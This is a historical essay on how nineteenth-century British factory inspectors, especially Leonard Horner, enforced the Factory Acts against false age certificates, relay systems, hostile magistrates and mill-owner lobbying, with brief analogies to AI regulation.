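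A false certificate also protected the owner, because the Act treated a certificate as sufficient evidence of age. Rickards began choosing the surgeons in Manchester, which dealt with unqualified and compliant doctors but not with swapped certificates. His office therefore advised its surgeons to keep duplicates and visit the mills from time to time to compare each duplicate with the child working under that name. The 1844 Act added a similar check on certificates from doctors the inspectors had not appointed. A magistrate had to countersign them, and could do so only with the child present and proof of the child's identity.

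Surgeons also needed a way to judge age that did not depend on the family's word. Martin describes Horner's experiments with height and the state of the teeth. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* reproduces a letter to Horner from James Harrison, a doctor in Preston, who had set a minimum height for each age: 4 feet 1 inch at eleven, 4 feet 2 inches at twelve and 4 feet 3 inches at thirteen. Harrison refused to certify anyone shorter. "The truth is rarely told," he wrote, because employers and parents both had good reasons to lie.

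Expected height differed by only an inch from one year of age to the next, so the height test must have given many wrong results. A tall eleven-year-old could pass for thirteen, and a badly fed thirteen-year-old would fail. But height was much harder to fake than a baptismal certificate. Judging age by appearance was less reliable, and an MP told the Commons in 1836 that children went for their age certificates in clothes that made them seem much older.

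Birth registration took years to become useful for checking children's ages. A child born in 1837 turned eight, the minimum age under the 1844 Act, in 1845, and thirteen only in 1850. In 1852 Horner was still telling his surgeons to judge by strength and appearance and to accept documents only in disputed cases. Martin thinks Horner probably had no legal right to insist on this. He may have had a practical reason, since a birth certificate could not prove that the child in front of the surgeon was the one it named.

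A case near Bury shows how long a false certificate could go undetected. In November 1838 Horner noticed a girl who looked very young to be working a twelve-hour day. Her father employed her as his piecer, an assistant who joined broken threads, and he admitted that she was between eleven and twelve. Her certificate, which gave her age as thirteen, was more than two years old. She had been little more than nine when she got it, and had been working twelve hours a day ever since. The surgeon who had signed it could not explain the error, and Horner, who thought him respectable, concluded that someone had deceived the surgeon. Horner also believed that the mill's owner had not known. The girl had probably been absent or in hiding on earlier visits. Although her papers were in order, Horner discovered the fraud by noticing how young she looked and then questioning her father.

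### Registers, time books and vouchers

Inspectors ordered mill owners to keep registers of children's hours and their absences through sickness. But the owner or his staff wrote the entries, so if he worked children for twelve hours and had his clerk write down eight, an inspector could not tell from the register.

The register was therefore most useful when compared with other evidence. The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act* reproduces an inspector's 1836 report on the firm of Taylor, Ibbotson & Co. The inspector first questioned the boys who worked there. They said they had started at six on the morning of Friday 27 May and finished at four on Saturday afternoon, 34 hours later, with breaks only for meals and one extra hour at midnight. He could hardly believe it, so he asked every boy the same questions, and they all gave the same answers. He looked at the firm's time book only after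 that, with one of the masters present. This order was sensible, because an owner who saw him studying the entries for a particular Friday could have told the boys what to say before he questioned them.

Inspectors also checked whether a mill could have run on the hours its owner claimed. Children under thirteen were allowed to work about eight hours a day, so a mill that ran for twelve needed three of them to do the work of two older children. Horner found that most mills with children under thirteen did not have the extra children. The owners told him that they managed without children under thirteen for the remaining four hours. But the committee of 1837–38 heard evidence that a mill would have to stop if it did not employ children of nine to twelve for the full twelve hours. This made the owners' explanation hard to believe, but an inspector could not prosecute on this evidence because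 he still did not know which child had worked too long, or on which day.

School vouchers could be worthless even when they were genuine. Horner once received one that the schoolmaster had signed with a mark instead of a name. When Horner asked him to read it aloud, the man admitted that he could not read. Elsewhere Horner found the school in the coal-hole, where the stoker heard lessons in between feeding the engine fire. Children might really have attended such schools for the required two hours a day, and the voucher recorded that, but Horner had to visit to find out whether anyone was teaching them. From 1844 inspectors could disqualify schoolmasters they thought incompetent.

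The 1844 Act also made false time records harder to maintain. Each mill had to set its hours by a public clock that the inspector had approved, and the owner had to post a notice of the starting, finishing and meal times. Women and young people all had to take their meals at the same time, and none could stay in a workroom during the break. Workers could now compare the official hours with the hours they actually worked, and an inspector who found a girl at her machine during the posted dinner hour could prove a violation without the register.

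### What workers could tell an inspector

Workers knew the real hours, but the 1833 Act gave them little reason to report them. An informant could receive up to half the fine, but anyone who brought a complaint had to give the accused written notice within fourteen days of the offence, so a worker had to tell his employer that he was complaining. Workers could also incriminate themselves. The Act fined parents twenty shillings for a child's illegal work unless they were not at fault, so a father who told an inspector his daughter's real age might be confessing to an offence. If an owner had not known of an offence, the court could convict the responsible workman instead.

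Some reformers had wanted larger rewards and heavier penalties. Hutchins and Harrison argue that neither would have persuaded workers to complain when doing so went against their own interests and their loyalty to one another. They think the government was right to rely on inspectors instead. But inspectors also needed witnesses, and Martin writes that magistrates could ignore the blatant intimidation of witnesses who depended on the accused for their living.

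The 1844 Act let inspectors and sub-inspectors question people alone. They could question anyone who had worked in the factory during the previous two months, including people who had left and no longer had a job there to lose. They could also require witnesses to sign a declaration that their statements were true. The Act also extended the time limit for a complaint from fourteen days to two months.

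Employers could influence what workers said. In the late 1840s, when some manufacturers were trying to overturn the Ten Hours Act, workers signed petitions for its repeal, but when questioned in person they said they had signed under threat of dismissal. Horner surveyed 10,270 adult men in the mills, and 70 per cent of them favoured a ten-hour day even if it meant lower wages. The men may have told an official what they thought he wanted to hear, but their answer is more credible because many of their employers would have disliked it.

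Horner also made a point of meeting the workers' Short-Time Committees on his travels and encouraged his sub-inspectors to listen to them. Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, warned the inspectors in 1844 that any communication with the committees would have "an injurious effect on the public service". Graham had some reason for concern, since the committees were campaigning to change the law that inspectors were supposed to apply impartially. Horner ignored the warning. Cawood credits this openness with many of Horner's most spectacular successes, including a case at Earby, near Colne.

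In May 1849 Horner and a sub-inspector named Jones visited the mill of Christopher Bracewell and his brothers, which stood in an open field outside the village. As they approached, they saw one of the brothers running from the house to the mill, which made them suspicious, but they searched and found nothing wrong. A few days later an anonymous informant wrote to Horner that Bracewell had hidden the under-age children in the privies when he saw the inspector coming, and that children at the mill worked thirteen to fourteen hours a day. Jones went back with the superintendent of police from Colne. He made his usual examination, then had the privies searched and found thirteen illegally employed children inside.

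Horner and Jones were experienced, had every legal power they needed and had seen the owner run, yet they found thirteen children only after someone told them where to look. The 1844 Act may have made the letter easier to send, because it required the notice on the factory wall to include the names and addresses of the inspector and sub-inspector.

Workers might also have wondered what else these officials reported to London. The inspectors answered to the Home Secretary, who was also responsible for public order, and Howell called the superintendents "a sort of factory police". Several leaders of the short-hours campaign were also prominent in Chartism, the mass movement for working men's votes that alarmed governments from the late 1830s. Horner wrote in 1840 that ignorance had led the Chartists' "deluded" followers into violence.

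None of this proves that the Home Office asked factory officials to report on Chartist agitation, or shows how any such request affected workers' trust. Some workers in Horner's district still trusted him enough to write to him in 1849. After his death, the Lancashire spinners sent his daughters a tribute to his impartiality.

### How the relay system hid overwork

What Hutchins and Harrison call the "spurious relay system" made all these kinds of evidence much less useful. Under this system, the owner sent workers out of the mill at different times of day, so that the full workforce was never there together. A relay could also be an ordinary shift, with one group of children working before dinner and another after it, which Horner recommended.

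Owners could do this because the law limited how many hours women and young people worked but let those hours fall anywhere between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. With a twelve-hour limit and an hour and a half for meals, that left an hour and a half to spare. The Ten Hours Act, fully in force from May 1848, increased the spare time to three and a half hours. Adult men's hours were not limited, so an owner could run his machines for twelve hours or more by rotating the men's helpers. In 1849 Horner reported that 114 mills in his district were employing women and young people in this way, generally from 6 a.m. to 7.30 p.m.

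The table shows how such a day could work. The times when workers had to leave come from one of Horner's reports, as an MP described it in Hansard's *factories bill*. Breakfast is from 8 to 8.30, and dinner, for this example, is from 1 to 2. Everyone starts at 6 a.m. and finishes at 7.30 p.m.

| Group | Sent out | Periods of work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 to 11 | 6–8, 8.30–9, 11–1, 2–7.30 | 10 hours |
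| B | 11 to 1 | 6–8, 8.30–11, 2–7.30 | 10 hours |
| C | 2 to 4 | 6–8, 8.30–1, 4–7.30 | 10 hours |
| D | 4 to 6 | 6–8, 8.30–1, 2–4, 6–7.30 | 10 hours |

Suppose an inspector arrives at ten in the morning and finds a sixteen-year-old girl from group A at her machine when she should be out of the mill. The overlooker says, and his register shows, that she is in group D and will go out at four. The inspector can test this only by waiting until four, and by then the overlooker knows he has to send her out. On a day with no inspector, she works straight through for twelve hours, but at any moment she looks the same as a girl working a legal ten. To prove the offence, the inspector would have to watch one worker from six in the morning until half past seven at night without anyone noticing.

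Manufacturers admitted that they could deceive inspectors. Hansard's *House Of Commons* for 14 March 1850 records Lord Ashley, who led the campaign for shorter hours in Parliament, reading out some of their remarks from Horner's 1848 report. An owner with more than 1,000 workers had told Horner that under relays he would have "no difficulty in cheating you, if you were actually living in the mill". A manager said that twenty inspectors would make no difference.

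Relays were hard on workers even when the owner kept to ten hours. Ashley also read a letter about a factory in Stalybridge that sent out 335 women and young people at different times of day, whatever the weather. Some lived two miles away and could do nothing useful with an hour or two off. Their ten hours of work could be spread over more than thirteen hours.

### The dispute over whether relays were legal

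The inspectors believed that Parliament had already banned relays in 1844. Section 26 of that year's Act counted every protected worker's hours from when the first child or young person started work in the morning. If that was 6 a.m., ten hours of work and an hour and a half of meals ended at 5.30 p.m. The inspectors held that no woman or young person could legally work after that, so they considered a woman at a loom at 6 p.m. proof of an offence. But the section did not explicitly require the hours to be continuous, and magistrates in different towns reached opposite conclusions. The government's Law Officers agreed with the inspectors, but many magistrates still refused to convict.

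Owners petitioned the Home Secretary, by now Sir George Grey, who sent the inspectors a letter advising them not to prosecute for a breach of "the letter of the Act", or for working young people in relays, unless they had reason to believe that those young people had worked longer than the law allowed. Cawood dates the letter to August 1849, but Hutchins and Harrison date it to 5 August 1848. The earlier date fits better with a Factory Office minute of 10 August 1848, which Cawood cites when discussing the inspectors' distrust of Grey.

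Grey's advice, though moderate in tone, required evidence that relays made almost impossible to get. Horner replied that relays "must virtually render nugatory the main purpose of the law" and violated its spirit as well as its letter. He asked Grey whether to stop interfering with the owners who used them. Grey answered that he did not intend to interfere with the inspectors' discretion, and the English inspectors continued to prosecute. In Scotland, Stuart publicly defended the owners' right to use relays.

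The government then took a test case, *Ryder v Mills*, to the Court of Exchequer, which ruled against the inspectors early in February 1850. Baron Parke said the court strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to ban relays. But it could punish the mill owner only if the Act plainly forbade what he had done, and the Act did not. There was good evidence of what Parliament had intended. Graham's department had told the inspectors in 1845 that their reading of the Act was correct, and Horner, who had helped to prepare it, said its framers had meant to stop relays. Hansard records that on 12 February Ashley asked Grey whether the government would change the law, and Grey replied that he had received the transcript of the judgment only that evening.

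### The fixed working day

Ashley introduced a short bill to ban relays, and Grey proposed a compromise that became the Act of 1850. According to R. W. Cooke-Taylor, a factory inspector whose later account is reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*, the compromise was to fix the period in which women and young people could work instead of counting their hours. The period ran from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. with an hour and a half for meals, which left ten and a half hours for work, half an hour more than the previous limit.

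Under the new rule, an inspector no longer needed to know when a particular worker had started or which group she was in. If he walked into an ordinary mill at a quarter past six and saw a woman at a machine, he had found an offence. He did not have to consult the register or ask her to testify against her employer.

But the Act left out children. As *The Industrial Revolution* points out, an owner could still use relays of children to help the men after the women had gone home. Lord Palmerston, a later Home Secretary, asked Horner to draft a further Act, and in 1853 Parliament applied the fixed day to children as well.

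The fixed day also banned some conduct that may have been harmless. In the debate on relays, an MP named Elliot argued that the problem was how some owners ran them, and that the mills in his part of the country had rules that avoided the hardships Horner described. He may have been right about those mills. But inspectors could not tell whether a relay was being run honestly, so a law that allowed honest relays would in practice have allowed dishonest ones too. AI regulators face a similar choice when the conduct they want to prevent is hard to observe. They can try to prove it case by case, or they can regulate something more visible and accept that this will also restrict some developers who were doing no harm.

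Many workers wanted Parliament to go further and limit the hours the machinery could run. That would have been even easier to enforce, since a running engine is hard to hide, but it would also have limited the hours of adult men. Parliament limited only the hours of women, young people and children. An inspector who visited after six still had to establish the age of any young man he found at work, but he no longer had to ask a woman's age, because the limit applied to women of every age.

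## How did mill owners resist, and what protected the inspectors?

An inspector with good evidence still had to convince the local magistrates, and in the cotton towns many magistrates were mill owners or mixed socially with them. Owners could also press Parliament to weaken the law. In the 1850s they formed a national association, which asked the Home Secretary to dismiss Leonard Horner.

### In court

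Henry Ashworth, a Bolton cotton manufacturer, opposed Horner for almost twenty years, although Horner had impressed him at first. In 1836 Ashworth told Edwin Chadwick that Horner was "free from personal feeling" and fined owners in every town, even the most respectable. The next year Horner prosecuted Ashworth's own firm, which had a good reputation as an employer, for many breaches of the Act, including employing children without a surgeon's certificate of age.

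Cawood describes a hearing at Bolton on 12 June 1837 at which the mill owners sat alongside the four magistrates, who let them make a public statement after the verdict. The magistrates dismissed three of the charges on technical grounds and convicted on three others. They fined the firm 60 shillings, plus 51 shillings in costs. The fine was one pound for each offence, when they could have imposed twenty.

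In May 1840 Horner took the firm to court again, this time over a child under thirteen. He produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that Horner had proved his case but acquitted the firm because it had not been "wilfully or grossly negligent", a defence the 1833 Act allowed. They fined the child's father 20 shillings plus costs instead.

In large firms, spinners and overlookers hired many of the children, so an owner could often claim in his defence that he had known nothing about a particular child. But magistrates did not have to accept this. In 1843 the Bury magistrates fined Harrisons of Heywood 20 shillings because they held owners responsible for what their overlookers did.

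Horner had complained about the magistrates before either Ashworth case. In January 1837 he reported that many reduced penalties "to an extraordinary extent", and he singled out those of Bury, Rochdale and Huddersfield. A Commons committee publicly rebuked the Lancashire magistrates in 1840 and proposed that mill owners should not hear factory cases. Parliament applied the same principle to age certificates in the *Factories Act 1844*, which barred magistrates from countersigning them if they or their father, son or brother ran a factory. The ban did not cover an owner's friends or business partners.

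After the inspectors lost their own power to convict, they depended entirely on magistrates for convictions, and manufacturers were still serving as magistrates when the relay cases came up a few years later. After one court dismissed a relay case three times, Horner reported that every factory in its area could use relays and he could do nothing to stop them. In 1849 he said that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions.

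Historians who have studied the prosecution records disagree about how biased magistrates were in general. In the relay cases, magistrates in the south and east of England usually supported the inspectors, which suggests that bias was worst where cotton manufacturers were the leading men of the district.

### In Parliament

On 14 March 1836, two weeks after the nine-hour limit began to apply to twelve-year-olds, Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill to exempt them. Mills could then have worked them for twelve hours a day. Cawood says Thomson acted under pressure from manufacturers. According to Hansard, Charles Hindley, the MP for Ashton, protested at once and reminded the House that the government had sent eminent medical men to the factory districts before it settled the limits.

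At the second reading on 9 May, Thomson presented the bill as modest, saying it had a single clause and its only purpose was to repeal one section of the Act (Hansard). *The Times* attacked it as leaving children "free to perish". The bill passed by two votes, and some newspapers accused mill owners of bribing MPs to support it.

A majority of two was too small for the government, and on 10 June Thomson told Lord Ashley that it would be extremely difficult to carry the bill any further. According to Hansard, he added that the responsibility for withdrawing it lay with the House of Commons. The owners had come close to undoing part of the Act less than three years after it passed. Their attempt also raised the inspectors' standing, because Lord John Russell, the Home Secretary, began to ask their advice on proposed changes to the law.

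Owners had more success with the details of new laws. Martin writes that interested parties often got escape clauses written into bills on their way through Parliament. These clauses attracted much less attention than an attempt to repeal protections for children, and an inspector might discover one only when he lost a case. Martin thinks Horner would probably have prosecuted more often if the law had had fewer such gaps. The best-documented change of this kind came in 1856, after a long dispute about fencing.

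### The fencing dispute

A mill's engine drove its machines through the mill-gearing, a system of wheels and long rotating shafts. Many of the shafts ran horizontally near the ceiling, and leather straps connected them to the machines below. In 1844 Parliament required owners to fence all mill-gearing securely. An owner who disagreed with an inspector about fencing a manufacturing machine could go to arbitration, but he had no right to arbitration about fencing the gearing.

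Owners argued from the start that a shaft more than seven feet above the floor needed no fence, because nobody could touch it. For nine years the inspectors did not fully enforce the fencing rule. But workers went near the high shafts to whitewash ceilings or oil the gearing, and some of them died. Workers on the floor were also in danger, because a strap could wrap around an unfenced shaft and pull them in.

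Some magistrates took the owners' view. In March 1850, after one court refused to convict over unfenced high shafts, Horner demanded that the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, condemn the decision as illegal. Grey did not. But Lord Palmerston, a later Home Secretary, told the inspectors that many accidents were due to their own failure to enforce the law. On 31 January 1854 the inspectors announced that owners would have to fence every shaft, whatever its height.

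The owners reacted immediately. Yarmie, in *Employers' Organizations in Mid-Victorian England*, describes a deputation of 85 delegates from 42 towns, including well-known Liberals such as Titus Salt and W. E. Forster. Palmerston suspended the January circular and the inspectors replaced it with a looser one, contrary to Yarmie's view that these early efforts made no impression on the government. Accidents did not fall, so the inspectors tightened the rule again in January 1855. The table shows how often the requirement changed.

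| Date | Rule for horizontal shafts more than seven feet up |
| --- | --- |
| 1844 | Act of Parliament: fence them securely, like all other mill-gearing |
| January 1854 | Inspectors' circular: fence them, whatever their height |
| March 1854 | Inspectors' circular: owners may use other means of protection |
| January 1855 | Inspectors' circular: fence them securely, but no method specified |
| 1856 | Act of Parliament: fence them only where women, young people or children are likely to touch them; arbitration in disputes over the rest |

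### The National Association of Factory Occupiers

In 1854 manufacturers in Manchester set up a Factory Law Amendment Association, with Henry Ashworth as president. At a meeting in March 1855 its members called Horner's prosecutions "highly disgraceful" and accused him of a "vindictive spirit". Horner was about seventy, and they hoped that such "a very old man" would soon retire. The charge of vindictiveness seems odd because, according to Martin, Horner dealt with many lesser offences by extracting a promise from the owner.

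The local societies merged in April into the National Association of Factory Occupiers, which Charles Dickens called the "Association for the Mangling of Operatives". It had subscribers in more than seventy towns and claimed that its members employed at least 250,000 people. It hoped to raise £5,000 by charging each member two shillings per horsepower, so a mill with a 100-horsepower engine would pay £10.

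Under its rules the Association could not try to change the legal hours of work or abolish inspection. This was a more moderate programme than that of the 1854 deputation, which had asked for an end to inspection. But some members wanted much more than a change to the fencing rules. At a meeting in Halifax, a man named Whitworth said they should try to repeal the Factory Act or remodel it completely. He complained that inspectors could search a mill at any time without a warrant, as if its owner were "the greatest scum of the earth".

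Yarmie records that the Association spent over £1,500 on deputations, advertising, management and defending owners prosecuted for leaving overhead shafts unfenced. Both owners it defended lost and had to pay costs. Its advertisements, which encouraged employers to ignore the new fencing rules, had more effect. Grey, who was Home Secretary again, called the Association a "combination to resist the law".

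Harriet Martineau, a well-known writer, also made the Association's case in a pamphlet, *The factory controversy* (1855). It attacked the inspectors and *Household Words*, the weekly magazine Dickens edited, which had published a series of articles on factory accidents. According to *Hard Times and the Factory Controversy* (Fielding and Smith, 1970), Martineau wrote the pamphlet on her own initiative and, after the *Westminster Review* rejected it, offered it to the Association, which paid her a hundred guineas. She therefore held these opinions before the owners paid her.

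In November 1855 the Association petitioned Grey to remove Horner from office.

### How strong was the owners' case?

The owners were right that the rules were confusing. They had received three circulars in a year, each asking for something different, and the last required secure fencing without explaining how to provide it. Grey told a deputation in March 1855 that he regretted the confusion. For the previous nine years, the inspectors had given little sign that they objected to unfenced high shafts. Owners could reasonably resent being prosecuted under a rule that the authorities had only just decided to enforce, although Parliament's wording in 1844 had been plain enough.

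There was also a real technical disagreement. The engineer Fairbairn reported in December 1853 that fencing horizontal shafts was neither practicable nor safe, which was serious evidence at the time. But by 1855 several large factories had fenced their shafts voluntarily, and the inspectors' reports showed that fencing reduced accidents. A factory manager told the inspector Thomas Howell that the shafts could and should be cased, and that an intelligent workman who spent all day among the machines could judge this as well as the gentlemen who calculated the cost.

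The argument that fencing cost too much was weak. Martineau warned that employers would give up manufacturing if they had to bear such burdens. But Sir John Kincaid, the inspector for Scotland, reported that one factory had fenced 350 feet of shafting for six pounds, or about fourpence a foot. One factory is not enough to establish the cost for the whole industry, and awkward layouts must have cost more to fence. But even at several times that price, fencing would hardly have ruined a large mill.

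Predictions of ruin were familiar by then. The economist Nassau Senior's *Letters on the Factory Act, as it affects the Cotton Manufacture* (1837) had argued against shorter hours on the theory that a mill's whole profit might depend on the last hour of the working day. Senior also wanted inspectors to concentrate on ventilation, drainage and education. Horner replied that some owners cared only about money and that nothing but "the strong arm of the law" would control them. Cawood notes that Senior had abandoned his strict views by 1847.

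The two sides in the fencing dispute used similar figures for deaths but drew different conclusions. The inspectors counted six deaths and thirteen mutilations from unfenced shafts in one half-year. Martineau put the deaths at twelve a year, out of more than four thousand people injured by machinery in textile factories, and argued that no other occupation had so small a proportion of deaths. She also held that anyone who climbed above seven feet was responsible for his own safety, even if his work took him there. Henry Morley, who wrote the magazine's articles, thought even one death was too many if a fence could have prevented it. Fielding and Smith compared the articles, the pamphlet and the magazine's reply, and concluded that Martineau's arguments were wrong. A low death rate was a poor reason to leave the shafts unfenced if fencing was cheap and effective.

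Owners had more reason to object that inspectors were both lawmakers and judges. Inspectors did hold both roles until 1844, and even afterwards Horner helped to draft the laws he enforced. He and his colleagues decided, through their circulars, how strictly to apply the fencing rule. The Association complained that they had "assumed to themselves the interpretation of the law". Martin finds that Horner often behaved as if he still had all his original powers. Horner's attempt in 1850 to get a minister to condemn a court's decision supports the owners' complaint.

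Mill owners also objected that Parliament had singled them out. The deputation of March 1855 told Grey that no other manufacturers had to put up with this kind of inspection, and that he should either exempt the mills or extend it to everyone. The 1833 commission had admitted that children in other industries were probably no better off. After 1860 Parliament met the objection by extending the law to other industries.

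### Arbitration by engineers

In 1856, after two magistrates had given contradictory decisions on the fencing rule, the Court of Queen's Bench rejected the owners' reading of it. Lord Campbell ruled that owners must obey the Act strictly. The Association then turned to Parliament, where the MP Wilson Patten introduced a bill on its behalf that spring. The bill passed despite opposition. In 1850 the inspectors had likewise got Parliament to change the law after losing the relay case.

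The 1856 Act required fencing only for mill-gearing that women, young people or children were likely to touch. If an inspector ordered an owner to fence any other part, the owner could demand arbitration by someone "skilled in the construction" of that kind of machinery. Most people who went near high shafts were there for special jobs such as repairs. The inspectors pointed out in January 1857 that the law now protected workers who passed close to the gearing every day and knew its dangers, but no longer protected those sent up to it occasionally.

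Horner had two objections to using engineers and machine makers as arbitrators. He said they studied how machinery was built and ran but had no close knowledge of how people got caught in it, which the men who worked beside it every day understood better. The engineers also sold machinery to factory owners, so they were unlikely to be impartial. Both objections apply to some of the people a government might ask to judge the safety of an AI model. An engineer who has built such systems may know little about how people misuse them, and may hope for more work from the developers.

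The inspectors responded by giving no notices that could lead to arbitration. They avoided losing cases before arbitrators they distrusted, but owners who left their high shafts bare no longer had to defend the decision to anyone. The inspectors never found out whether the engineers would have been as biased as Horner expected. The Association won no other change to the Factory Acts.

### What kept the inspectors in post

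The law gave Horner little protection, since the Crown could dismiss an inspector at will. He also could not rely on Lord Brougham, who had helped him get the job but lost office and later became hostile to Horner's efforts to enforce the Act.

The inspectors' best protection was their duty to report twice a year. The government published the reports, and nearly every national and local newspaper carried them. MPs used them to argue for new laws, and in time Home Secretaries quoted them too. The press might therefore report on an owner who defied an inspector, or a magistrate who let him off. The Association complained that the inspectors took the "unusual liberty" of reporting to Parliament and then used their reports to accuse manufacturers as a class of wrongdoing.

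One of Morley's articles shows how widely a detail from the reports could spread. It described a factory girl who had been playing on some bags of wool when a shaft caught her pinafore, lifted her up, tore off her left arm at the shoulder and broke the other. Fielding and Smith trace the story to a surgeon's note in the inspectors' report for the half-year ending October 1853. Dickens meant to mention the accident in *Hard Times*, with a footnote to Morley's article, but cut the reference before publication.

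Ministers tried to control what the inspectors wrote. An early Home Office rule barred them from discussing controversial subjects in their reports, and Martin finds that the Home Office frequently required Horner to revise his. In February 1856 he refused to revise a report which said that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately flouting the intention of the law in recent fencing cases that the inspectors had lost. He had told his daughter in 1849 that his reports would give the facts "whether they tell against the government or not". He was harder to silence because Parliament required the reports. CAISSI, the American testing centre, lacks this kind of protection now that it no longer publishes its research.

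The London press was mostly on the inspectors' side. *The Times* printed extracts from their reports and praised Horner, and *Punch* also supported him. The support of *The Times* was partly luck. The paper had once idolised Brougham, then quarrelled with him over the Poor Law and took up the inspectors' cause. In the north, the *Leeds Mercury* was often hostile, and the *Manchester Guardian* encouraged mill owners to demand Horner's dismissal. Horner used his support in the press by sending information to newspapers, and one Home Secretary after another reprimanded him for it.

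Horner was more tactful with the politicians themselves. Cawood contrasts him with Edwin Chadwick, who fought his ministers openly. Horner accepted an invitation to stay with Sir Robert Peel and wrote deferentially to Sir James Graham about matters unrelated to factories. Neither Peel nor Graham had been keen to give inspectors more power, but Graham came to rely on Horner when revising the law in 1844.

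The decision on the petition of November 1855 was still Grey's. He had never been much of an ally, as the relay dispute had shown, but he refused to dismiss Horner. He also reprimanded Horner for provoking the owners and told him to moderate the comments in his reports. Cawood describes the reprimand as a response to the petition, but the letters cited for it date from June 1855, so it more likely followed the attacks of that spring. If so, Horner was already under instructions to tone down his reports when he refused to revise one the following February.

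Cawood admits it is unclear why Grey and Palmerston, by then prime minister, turned the owners down. Palmerston was an old acquaintance of Horner's from Edinburgh. As Home Secretary, he had found Horner efficient, and he took a paternal interest in factory children. Cawood suspects Horner might not have been so lucky if Russell had still been prime minister.

Cawood also argues that the refusal established the principle that outside lobbying could not cost a civil servant his job. One case is weak evidence for that, especially since the government had forced Chadwick out of the General Board of Health only a year earlier, at the request of hostile engineers and doctors. Horner stayed for another four years, until he chose to retire.

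## How well did enforcement work?

Inspection made the factory law matter in a way that thirty years of visitors and magistrates had not. The Victorian essay *Factory Act Legislation* described the earlier Acts as practically without result and dated progress from 1833. This is widely accepted, but historians still argue about whether the inspectors prosecuted enough, whether magistrates treated them fairly, and whether it was the Acts that took young children out of the mills.

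The argument has lasted partly because nobody can count the offences the inspectors never found. Bartrip (1983), in *State Intervention in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*, points out that compliance cannot be measured, and that a law may produce some compliance even if nobody enforces it. Accident figures are not much better, because they depend on how diligently owners reported accidents and also reflect safer technology and better medicine.

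### Horner and Stuart

When Leonard Horner took over Lancashire in 1836, he began by telling owners what the law required. According to Cawood, Horner published a detailed extract from the regulations in the newspapers, with specimen registers and time books, and sent a circular to every manufacturer. In August he wrote privately that a great many people were breaking the Act "very grossly" and that only "some good examples" would stop them. In his first five weeks he visited 596 mills and began proceedings against 114 owners, which would be nearly one in five of the mills he visited if each owner had one mill.

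James Stuart, who took over Scotland when Horner left, preferred not to prosecute. When he found an offence, he made informal protests to the owner, which he called "remonstrances". He also weakened enforcement outside his own district by lobbying two Home Secretaries, Sir James Graham and Sir George Grey, to reduce the penalties after his colleagues had won cases.

Scottish mills differed from Lancashire mills, so comparing the two districts could mislead. But Horner had brought prosecutions in Scotland under the same Act and with the same powers, and the policy there changed after Stuart replaced him. How strictly the law applied to a Scottish mill owner therefore depended heavily on the character of one official.

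It is much harder to say how far owners' behaviour differed. A district might have few recorded offences because its owners obeyed the law or because its inspector seldom prosecuted. For Lancashire there is at least Horner's own assessment, in his January 1839 report (reproduced by The Peel Web). He wrote that the main provisions were "fairly observed in the majority of instances" and that he had needed to prosecute in many others. He expected little improvement until Parliament fixed the law.

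Horner also reported that his staff had met more forged and falsified baptismal certificates in the last quarter than in any earlier period. The increase may partly reflect better detection, but it also suggests that the age limit had begun to have some force, because people had little reason to forge certificates unless they expected someone to ask for them.

### Why did inspectors prosecute so little?

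Even Horner prosecuted only a small share of the violations he found. Martin concludes that Horner followed an informal principle of minimal prosecution from the beginning, "quite as much as the other Inspectors". Instead, he accepted promises to comply, mostly over paperwork such as missing notices or faulty age certificates. He was more willing to prosecute over long hours, but only if he thought persuasion would fail or the owner had already broken a promise.

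The sociologist W. G. Carson gave the best-known explanation in *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979). Offences were so common, and many of the offenders so respectable, that full enforcement would have meant treating much of the manufacturing class as criminals. To avoid this, inspectors relied on advice and warnings and prosecuted only the worst cases. Over time, officials and owners came to regard ordinary breaches as a normal part of running a factory, and hardly anyone thought of them as real crimes, although they remained crimes in law. Carson believed that this attitude outlived the conditions that produced it and still influenced the enforcement of safety law in the twentieth century.

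Peter Bartrip and P. T. Fenn replied in 1980 that the inspectors' policy was a sensible use of scarce staff. Each official had well over a hundred mills to cover. A prosecution took time to prepare, required witnesses who might lose their jobs, and could end in an acquittal or a fine of one pound. At the pace of Horner's first weeks in Lancashire, an inspector who spent two days on a case could have made about seven visits instead. If a warning would get a child out of the mill, the inspector did more good by giving one and going on to the next mill.

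The fencing dispute partly tests the two explanations. The inspectors tolerated unfenced high shafts for nine years, then began to enforce the rule when Lord Palmerston pressed them, though their staff had not grown much. A shortage of staff therefore cannot fully explain their earlier tolerance. Carson's account fits better here, since the inspectors had apparently come to accept an illegal practice as normal. But their avoidance of arbitration after 1856 looks more like the calculation that Bartrip and Fenn describe.

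Both explanations can be true of the same officials. The gaps in the law that Martin blames also kept cases out of court, because a failed prosecution showed every other owner in the district how to evade the law.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If Bartrip and Fenn are right, more staff and larger fines should produce more prosecutions. If Carson is right, inspectors who have spent years excusing an offence may go on excusing it even with the means to prosecute. Someone outside the service may then have to push them, as Palmerston did.

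The effect of a warning also depends on what happens to an owner who ignores it. Owners took Horner's warnings seriously because he had prosecuted 114 owners within weeks of arriving. An owner who broke a promise to him could expect a summons, while Stuart's owners had much less reason to expect one. The two men may have used similar words on a first visit, so a count of their warnings would not show this difference.

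### What do conviction rates show?

A. E. Peacock challenged the gloomy view of the courts in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts, 1833–55* (1984), arguing that prosecution under the early Acts had largely succeeded. Bartrip, in *Success or failure* (1985), and Nardinelli, in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985), responded in the *Economic History Review*, and Peacock answered them in *Factory Act Prosecutions: A Hidden Consensus?* (1985). Godfrey noted in *Judicial impartiality and the use of criminal law against labour* (1999) that considerable study of the prosecution records had still not produced agreement on how impartially magistrates applied the Acts.

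Conviction rates are hard to use as a measure of enforcement, mainly because inspectors chose which cases to bring. In a district with a hundred offences, an inspector who prosecutes only the ten strongest cases and wins nine has a conviction rate of 90 per cent. An inspector who prosecutes fifty out of a hundred and wins thirty has a rate of only 60 per cent, but has secured more than three times as many convictions. A high rate may mean that the magistrates were fair, or that the inspector had learned what they would accept and dropped every other case.

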